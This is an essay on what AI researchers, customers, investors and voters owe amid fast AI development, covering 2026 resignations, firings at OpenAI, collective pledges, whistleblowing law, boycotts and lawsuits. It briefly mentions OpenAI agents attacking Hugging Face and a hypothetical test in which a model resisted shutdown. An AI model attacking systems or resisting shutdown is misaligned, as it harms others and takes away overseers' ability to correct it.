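Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and, for the last four months, at Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervene or the companies slow down together.

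He appealed mainly to other researchers, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He urged them to call for different conditions, which people can do without resigning.

The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger and two other safety researchers at Anthropic supported Coxon's account (Fortune, 2026). Others complained that it was vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon named no dangerous project, published no documents and proposed no law, so he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She also suggests that his lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they need not prove a case first.

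Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. He did not need secret documents to make this complaint, because the companies openly admit that they are racing. The demand for documents would be fair if he had accused Anthropic of hiding a failed test.

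Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, left in July 2026 and gave his warning in September, a week after Coxon's. According to Mediafax's *IA „ne-ar putea ucide pe toți* (2026), he wrote that AI could kill everyone and that people might run out of time to prevent it. He said people have only an extremely rudimentary understanding of how to make AI systems truly want what people want. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that a colleague, Josh Engels, also resigned and said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Coxon's example may have made it easier for Chughtai to speak, but Chughtai also cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer.

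Some people have resigned publicly over issues other than extinction. Alex Turner, who writes online as turntrout, resigned from Google DeepMind because Google sold AI to the military without ruling out its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He first spent months trying to prevent this from inside the company. One advantage of trying internally first is that the employee can later tell the public how the company responded.

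### The letter and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

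akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386. Amodei signed it, which suggests how little it asked of the companies. But nearly a quarter of the first signatories preferred not to give their names, even to a mild request that the head of a leading company supported.

Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed later. OpenAI dismissed her, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni at the start of October. All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to inspection. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for bad intentions. Balesni had proposed that the companies agree not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

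Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model on 1 September, and the company began looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. A week later OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

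The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

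OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself.

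Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence, but it would probably also say little if the evidence were weak. Current employees have to guess what their colleagues did wrong. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside evaluators. Such rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, and OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

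### Whether any of this has changed anything

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of Anthropic's main rivals agreed. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

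It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors changed his mind. Five days before Coxon resigned, state legislators had called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a bill to suspend AI development until there is a federal regulator, according to The Straits Times.

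The evidence about the attack came largely from METR's investigation, which depended on help from people inside OpenAI, including Korbak. Coxon described METR's report as a shock. So the employees who stayed and helped investigators, the best known of whom have since lost their jobs, may have had at least as much influence as those who left.

Leaving can also weaken the people who remain. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. The team was already short of computing power, so it might not have survived even if they had stayed.

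Little evidence suggests that refusals have slowed the industry. The strongest possible example is Google, where several employees resigned over an April deal with the Pentagon. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late by August, and some people at the company partly blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). But several of Google's top researchers had left for competing AI companies, so its delay may have meant faster progress elsewhere. Fortune counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the frontier companies since 2023, and AI has advanced faster since then.

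### Why nobody refuses alone

A group of researchers might achieve what one of them can't. Suppose 100 researchers at the frontier companies all think the next training run is too dangerous. If at least 60 refuse to work on it, the companies will have to call it off. Otherwise it will go ahead. Everyone who refuses will lose her job either way.

Suppose each researcher values stopping the run at 5 and keeping her job at 1, so losing the job counts as −1. They could also sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only if at least 60 people sign it. The table shows what Ruth, one of the 100, gains or loses.

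| Others who refuse, or who sign the pledge | Ruth refuses outright | Ruth signs the pledge | Ruth does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 4 | 4 | 5 |

If Ruth thinks she would be the only one to refuse, she will expect to lose her job for nothing. The other 99 can reason the same way, so all 100 may continue work they all want to stop. Philosophers and economists call this an assurance problem, because people will do their part only if they are assured that enough others will do theirs.

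Ruth's refusal is decisive only if exactly 59 others refuse. If each of the others independently had a 60% chance of refusing, the probability of exactly 59 refusals among them would be about 8%. Judging by her own interests alone, Ruth should then refuse only if stopping the run is worth at least about 12 times as much to her as keeping her job. If each had a 30% chance, the probability would be less than one in a billion.

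These expectations also affect what she owes to other people. If stopping the run would lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, her refusal would save about 6.7 million lives in expectation in the first case and about 0.06 in the second. Her duty to prevent harm by refusing is overwhelming in the first case and slight in the second, although the work is equally dangerous in both. On Kutz's view of complicity, she might still have a duty not to take part.

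The pledge removes the risk of losing a job for nothing. If only 40 people sign, they all keep working. So Ruth can have a strong duty to sign even when she has little reason to refuse alone, because signing requires almost no sacrifice from her and could do a great deal of good.

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the pledge. If 60 others have signed, Ruth does best by keeping her job and letting them make the sacrifice. This temptation disappears if the shame of exploiting them would bother her more than losing her job. The organisers could also make people deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke the pledge. And if the companies believe the pledge, they may give in before anyone has to leave.

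In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Someone leaked the letter when it had 505 signatures, and the number rose to 737 of about 770 employees. Signing became safer as the total grew. Altman returned within days, and nobody had to carry out the threat. But Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left, and many employees had valuable shares to protect, so the episode doesn't show that staff would take a similar risk for the sake of safety.

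A real pledge about safety would face other difficulties. Nobody knows how many signatories it would need, and the number will rise as AI takes over more of the research. Early signatories could lose their jobs if a manager saw the list, so someone trustworthy outside the companies should keep the names secret until enough people have signed. The pledge should also cover several companies, because a walkout at the most careful one could give the lead to a rival. Joliot made much the same point about laboratories when he rejected Szilard's plan for secrecy.

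"Pacing the Frontier" showed researchers how many others were worried, though it didn't commit anyone to refuse anything. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that its signatories made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the frontier companies, far below the 60% in the example. Coxon's appeal may matter most in the same way, if it leads researchers to expect more of one another.

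### Company heads who call for a slowdown

Amodei says the industry must slow down, while Anthropic continues to build more powerful models. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the explanations Amodei's critics give for this range from a marketing ploy before the company sells shares to sincere but inadequate concern.

His defence is partly the same as Ruth's, that acting alone might achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. In an assurance problem, by contrast, each company is content to slow down if the others will, so a trustworthy way of checking on one another may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma each would still want to cheat, so someone would have to punish cheating.

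Amodei's plan has elements of both. Outside evaluators would check what each company does, and companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits with government support. Governments would then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. In November he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI systems.

Still, his position differs from Ruth's. She would have to find 59 allies among people she may never have met. Only a few companies lead his field, and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed with him on the day his essay appeared. He can also decide how fast one of those companies moves, and he profits more than almost anyone from its success.

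He also wouldn't stop just because everyone else did. He writes that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for achieving safety. That is compatible with believing safety is possible, but the belief leaves open what evidence would make the company stop.

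So the need for coordination excuses Amodei only from steps he can't usefully take alone. He deserves credit for letting evaluators in without waiting for his rivals. But he concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and Anthropic has been speeding up. He could answer the charge of making excuses with a precise conditional promise. For instance, Anthropic could promise not to train models beyond a stated size for six months if three named rivals accept the same limit and let evaluators check it.

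The heads of other AI companies have promised less. Altman agreed to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing those agents at the time.

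### The antitrust suit

A conditional promise between competitors may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that Amodei's essay and the other heads' replies on 12 September amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

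Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, and object only to the companies doing so together.

This would allow the least likely kind of slowdown. If a company can't slow down without losing its lead, telling it to act alone is like telling Ruth to refuse without asking what the other 99 will do. But the plaintiffs have a point about who should decide, because companies that agree to release weaker products could use safety as a pretext for protecting their profits, and customers would have no way to tell.

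Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, because nobody has fixed any terms. An actual agreement would carry more antitrust risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for a waiver before starting them. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem and make the decision accountable to voters.

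### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

Resigning with a warning is not always whistleblowing, which usually means revealing an organisation's wrongdoing or hidden dangers from inside. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for justified whistleblowing in the early 1980s. He thought employees owe their employer some loyalty, so they need a good reason to go public. In his view, they are permitted to do so if they meet the first three conditions below, and required to if they meet all five.

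1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, usually up to the board.
4. The employee has, or can get, documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

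Coxon meets the first condition if extinction is a serious enough possibility, although De George wrote about harm that will happen. Coxon has not publicly described taking his worries to his manager or the board, but there was little point in telling Anthropic's leaders about a danger they already discuss in public. He does not meet the fourth condition, because he published no documents and said he had not seen the company compromise safety. On De George's account, he was at most permitted to speak.

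Coxon may not have needed even that permission. The journalist Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he revealed no private information about either company, and loyalty gives people little reason to keep quiet about what their employer already admits.

Now suppose Ruth finds a report showing that a model resisted being shut down in a test, and that her manager has told regulators the model passed. She complains to her manager, then to the board, and neither acts. She has the report, and regulators could block the release. She meets all five conditions, so she has a duty to tell the regulators, though not necessarily to publish the whole report, because publishing it might help others build the same model.

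De George's last two conditions protect employees from having to ruin themselves for nothing, but they are too strict if read as requiring probable success. If a release had a 1% chance of killing a million people, and Ruth's warning had a 10% chance of stopping it, she would save 1,000 lives in expectation. The fourth condition also lets a company reduce its employees' duties by withholding evidence from them.

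Another philosopher, Michael Davis, later argued that a whistleblower's duty comes mainly from complicity. On his view, employees must speak out if they justifiably believe that their work will otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing. This explains why Ruth would have a greater duty than a visitor who happened to see the report. But it also seems to imply that quitting quietly would be enough, since her work would then contribute nothing further, even though the people the model endangers would still need to know.

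### What the law protects

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked for protection when they raise concerns about risk. They wanted anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to speak publicly if those channels failed. Some of what they asked for has since become law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier companies to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act, or for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal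 authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers or to private evaluators such as METR. If Korbak could show that his internal warnings met the act's test and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Other employees in California can rely on an older law that protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors.

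The main US federal whistleblower protections cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud. They could protect an employee who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that an AI company has misled investors about its safety tests, but they don't clearly protect one who reports a danger when no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

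The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. They may go to a public authority without first telling their employer. If their employer then punishes them, it must prove that it did so for another reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, if going to the authorities would be pointless or would risk retaliation, or if the public faces an imminent danger. Ruth could therefore be freer to warn the public about the same model if she worked in Paris rather than San Francisco.

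## What citizens, customers and investors owe

Most people will never work at an AI company, but many pay for a chatbot, own AI shares through a pension fund, give to charity or vote. Each of these affects how companies build AI, though usually only slightly.

### Customers and the effect of one subscription

Suppose a violinist pays $20 a month for a chatbot and thinks its maker is racing recklessly towards superintelligence. If she cancels, the company loses $240 a year and won't notice. The effects of cancelling therefore seem to give her no reason to do it.

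The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered this kind of excuse in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). He imagined a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th leads the butcher to order again, and 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has one chance in 25 of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which averages to one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

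An AI company might buy one block of chips for every 100,000 subscribers. Suppose each block brings advanced AI forward by 53 minutes, as a year of Ruth's work might. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then on the earlier figures a 53-minute delay saves about 1,100 lives on balance, or about one for every 90 people who cancel for a year. If research removes only a twentieth, the same delay causes 950 more deaths than it prevents, so cancelling does about as much harm as it did good in the first case. The violinist therefore needs a view about whether slower development is safer before she can use Kagan's argument to decide what to do.

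Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers hold stock, so one purchase may be far less likely to change an order than Kagan's average suggests. AI companies have slack too. Suppose one has budgeted for 10 million subscribers and will give up a block of chips only if the number falls below 9.8 million. Suppose also that the actual number follows a bell curve around the expected one and is within 50,000 of it about two-thirds of the time.

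| Expected number of subscribers | Chance that one cancellation is decisive |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 370 million |
| 9.9 million | 1 in 930,000 |
| 9.8 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| 9.7 million | 1 in 930,000 |

A customer who cancels alone, as in the top row, has practically no effect on the order. If a boycott has already brought the expected number close to 9.8 million, a customer who joins has nearly as good a chance of changing the order as Kagan's reasoning implies. Budolfson's objection is therefore strong against cancelling alone but weak against joining a large boycott. It is also weaker over several years, because each new budget starts from the money the company actually received.

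Julia Nefsky doubts that every case contains a decisive step. Where harm builds up in steps too small to notice, as with Parfit's torturers, there may be no single step that makes anyone worse off. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argues that people can still help to bring about a result if it is not yet settled and could fail partly because too few of them act. On her view, the violinist has a reason to join a boycott that might succeed, but none to join one that is certain to fail or has already succeeded. Kagan's reasoning probably applies to chip orders, because companies buy chips in whole numbers. Nefsky's account suits vaguer effects, such as how respectable it is to use a company's products.

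### What boycotts have achieved

The largest boycott of an AI company so far is QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI that gathered support in early 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the organisers objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to the American immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. At that point they reported 17,000 pledges to cancel. On 28 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon over unrestricted access broke down, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified network. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reports that the campaign soon claimed 1.5 million participants, a total that includes people who only shared a message or signed up on the website.

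Using data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often that Saturday as the day before. The number of Americans using it fell by 13% in a day, but by Sunday it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide use rose by 3% on Monday. Claude benefited more from the dispute. It overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and on 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

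In June, the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). Evidence that it slowed AI development is hard to find, and it was poorly designed to do so because the alternatives it recommended included Gemini and Claude. Customers who switched to either one moved their money from one frontier company to another. They may still have shown AI companies that refusing a military contract can win customers, which matters to someone who worries about surveillance or autonomous weapons but does little for the violinist, who worries about superintelligence.

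Leaving the free version may even help a company. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* points out that free users consume OpenAI's computing power, although losing them might worry investors.

In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI, which would avoid the problem of customers switching to a rival. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, does not expect extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-made pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, and wants a pause until the systems are trustworthy. He expects critics to ask about China, and answers that it is time to make a deal with it. Only governments can make that deal, so his boycott would have to work mainly by putting pressure on them. It would also be hard on some people, such as a dyslexic student who relies on a chatbot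 to check her essays.

The violinist therefore probably has no duty to cancel her subscription on her own. She has a much stronger reason to join an organised boycott that makes a specific demand, such as letting outside evaluators test each model before release. An employer that buys 10,000 subscriptions could make the same demand alone, and has less excuse for not trying.

### Investors and donors

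Someone who buys existing shares in an AI company pays another investor, not the company. When the company sells new shares, it receives the money itself. If Anthropic raised $50 billion by selling new shares to the public, an investor who declined to buy $10,000 worth would withhold one five-millionth of the total, and somebody else would probably buy those shares at almost the same price. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen studied investors who avoid companies on ethical grounds, and concluded that such investors raise the companies' cost of capital too little to change what the companies do.

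Shareholders rank low on most accounts of complicity, but someone could still refuse to profit from work she thinks is wrong. Large investors can do more by keeping their shares than by selling them. A pension fund with 2% of a company can question its directors, vote against them, and announce what would make it sell. The fund's members can ask how it votes. Members should also be a little suspicious of their own opinions, since people whose retirement depends on AI shares have a motive to think AI needs no regulation.

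Donors have an advantage over customers because they can choose a small organisation. When the violinist in the example above cancels her subscription for a year, she delays AI by about three hundredths of a second on average. If she gives the $240 she saves to a group that drafts AI laws on an annual budget of $1 million, she funds about two hours of its work. That work may not do any good, and a duty to rescue leaves her free to give the money to a malaria charity instead. But if she cancels because she fears AI, how she uses the money may matter more than the cancellation.

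### Voters

Voters, unlike customers and investors, can help put the same limit on every company at once. Suppose the violinist's vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate's policies would lower the chance of everyone dying by one hundredth of a percentage point. Her vote then saves 0.08 lives on average, about seven times as many as cancelling her subscription does on the favourable assumption about safety research. If she has only a 60% chance of picking the better candidate, the figure falls to 0.016. A duty to vote for safer AI would therefore consist largely of finding out which policies make it safer.

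The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the pace was too fast.

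Coxon's warning does not seem to have created this view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% had already said much the same in a February survey, though the two polls may differ in wording.

However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of the 2,051 adults it surveyed in mid-September wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

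The majority's view matters to the complaint that AI companies endanger people who have no say, because it shows that many of those people would object to the current pace if asked. The majority can still be wrong about what is safe. Voting gives people only a crude way to object. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so someone who wants slower AI has to look at individual candidates or write to whoever wins.

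### Young's shared responsibility

Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote for people in this position. Her paper "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006) discusses shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops. No single shopper causes the workers' conditions, and most shoppers break no rule, but together they help keep an unjust process going.

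Young distinguished shoppers' responsibility from liability, which applies to people at fault for a past harm. Shoppers need not be at fault. They are responsible for changing the process in future, which they can do only by organising with others. How much each person should do depends on four things.

| Consideration | What it means | Who has more of it in the case of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Being able to influence the process | Pension funds and large business customers |
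| Privilege | Gaining from the process | Shareholders, and professionals whom AI makes more productive |
| Interest | Having much to gain from changing it | Workers whose jobs AI may replace |
| Collective ability | Belonging to a group that can already act together | Members of unions, universities, churches and professional societies |

The violinist has little power, but her orchestra may have a union. On Young's view, she would do better to raise the issue of AI at the union's next meeting than to cancel her subscription without telling anyone.

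This applies only if AI development is unjust, and the best evidence of injustice is that the people who decide on the danger do not answer to the people who bear it. AI development also differs from the clothing trade, where thousands of firms and millions of shoppers produce a result that nobody chose. A few companies decide which frontier models to train, so people can hold those companies liable as well, which Young allows.

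Martha Nussbaum objected that Young let people off too lightly. If forward-looking responsibility never involves blame, someone can ignore an injustice for ten years and still deserve no blame. Nussbaum seems right, but people can't organise against every injustice. A nurse who spends her free evenings campaigning against sweatshops can reasonably leave AI to others.

AI experts assign most of the responsibility to groups other than citizens, customers and investors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). After each round, they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

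The study's experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies, such as regulators, median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received medians of 2 or 3. The results put users' responsibility at "moderate" at most, though the study's discussion describes it as moderate to high for many risks. Yet the experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable. One wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

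The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the public's low ratings don't show that it has little duty. A low score may only mean that one person can do little alone, which Young would accept. Between 34 and 163 experts who said they knew the area rated each risk, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The study also gives the public a reason to organise. Competition discourages developers from being careful, and they can lobby governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups rated highest, may both fail to act. The study cites a further worry that as AI replaces human work, people will lose the influence they now have through strikes, purchases and votes, which would make organising harder later.

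### Asking a court to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They make a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, that the companies are creating a public nuisance (Nagle, *Just the Docs*). They want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their best current systems, and to stop AI from directing AI research on its own. One plaintiff said in a statement that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future" (Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

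The nonprofits must first show they are entitled to sue. They argue that the companies' work has forced them to divert money and staff from other projects, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa notes that the case will test the extent to which organisations that have suffered no direct harm can sue AI companies.

A deeper objection is that judges shouldn't decide whether to restrict AI. When a resident of Hawaii sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff answers in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that neither had acted. OpenAI's reply is too sweeping, because courts can stop a factory from poisoning a river without waiting for a new law. But a judge in San Francisco is badly placed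 to weigh a risk of extinction against future cures on behalf of the whole world. The suit seems more useful for bringing evidence into the open and prompting Congress to act than for setting permanent policy.

Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI spokesman, responding to a suit by Florida, also called for policies that cover the whole industry and not "just one company". The nonprofits partly address this by suing five companies, although a Californian order would not bind developers in China.

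The subscribers who sued in September want the opposite, since they object to the companies agreeing to slow down. Even so, their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety, according to The Korea Times. One person could easily want both a better chatbot for her $20 a month and, for her children's sake, slower AI development.

### Stigma

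Some critics of AI companies want the public to treat AI work as shameful, much as many people now treat selling tobacco. They hope this would make it harder for the companies to recruit staff and raise money. They also oppose making exceptions for safety jobs, because they think approving of some jobs would weaken the message.

Stigma might deter the researchers who worry most about safety. Suppose 1,000 researchers would accept jobs at frontier companies, and 200 of them worry about safety. If stigma deters half of the worried ones but only a twentieth of the others, 860 remain. The workforce shrinks by 14%, but the share who worry falls from 20% to 12%. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how much the worried researchers achieve in those jobs.

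Shaming everyone equally is also unfair. A cleaner, a security engineer and a pretraining researcher contribute very differently, and any of them may sincerely believe the danger is small. Critics can avoid most of this unfairness by condemning particular acts, such as releasing a model after a failed safety test, and by asking employees to defend their work in public.

### Displaced workers and a ban

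In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think workers who lose their jobs could force governments to ban frontier AI research. They argue that a ban is hard to keep in place because it needs broad and lasting support. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win that support. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a company can call an accident a fixable fault, and that there may be no serious accident before a fatal one. They think mass unemployment is harder to explain away and would also bring in unions and small businesses, which could press for a ban in many countries at once.

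The plan works only if jobs disappear quickly. If they disappear slowly, governments can ease discontent with concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might at first have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this plan is ethically dubious, but defend it partly on the grounds that people normally accept automation even when it costs some workers their jobs, because nearly everyone gains in the long run. That defence doesn't fit the plan well. An employer who replaces a clerk with a machine doesn't want her to suffer, whereas the plan depends on her suffering and involves withholding help to make sure of it. The campaigners would also have to hide their aim from the workers they were recruiting, and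 Sterri and Skjelbred concede that publicity could defeat the strategy.

Unemployment could increase other dangers by giving skilled, angry people a motive to misuse AI or by bringing authoritarian governments to power. The backlash might also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred expect companies to automate many jobs before they build anything that threatens humanity, because investors want profits first. But companies are already automating AI research, so a dangerous system could arrive while most lorry drivers still have work.

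Unions can campaign against dangerous AI without any of this. They could demand both support for displaced workers and limits on frontier research, and tell their members why.

### Supporting faster development

Other citizens think they should support AI development. Suppose a voter believes that AI has a one in ten thousand chance of causing human extinction and would prevent half of all deaths. Even if delaying AI for a year removed the whole risk, it would save only 820,000 lives in expectation, while 30 million people would die whom AI would have saved. She would then have a strong reason to vote against a pause, and she could use Young's account to argue for organising against rules that keep treatments from the sick.

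Like President Trump, she may also fear that a slower United States would lose to China. That is a reason to want a lead, but it supports a race only if the lead would be safe to use and other countries would not agree to limits. In any case, she has no reason to oppose every safeguard. Faster clinical trials would bring cures sooner whatever happens to frontier research, and a two-week outside test is a short delay if it can catch a dangerous model.

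### The limits of protest

On 9 November, people protested outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices against its share sale, which they feared could contribute to a financial crash. Police arrested five of them for blocking an employee entrance, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

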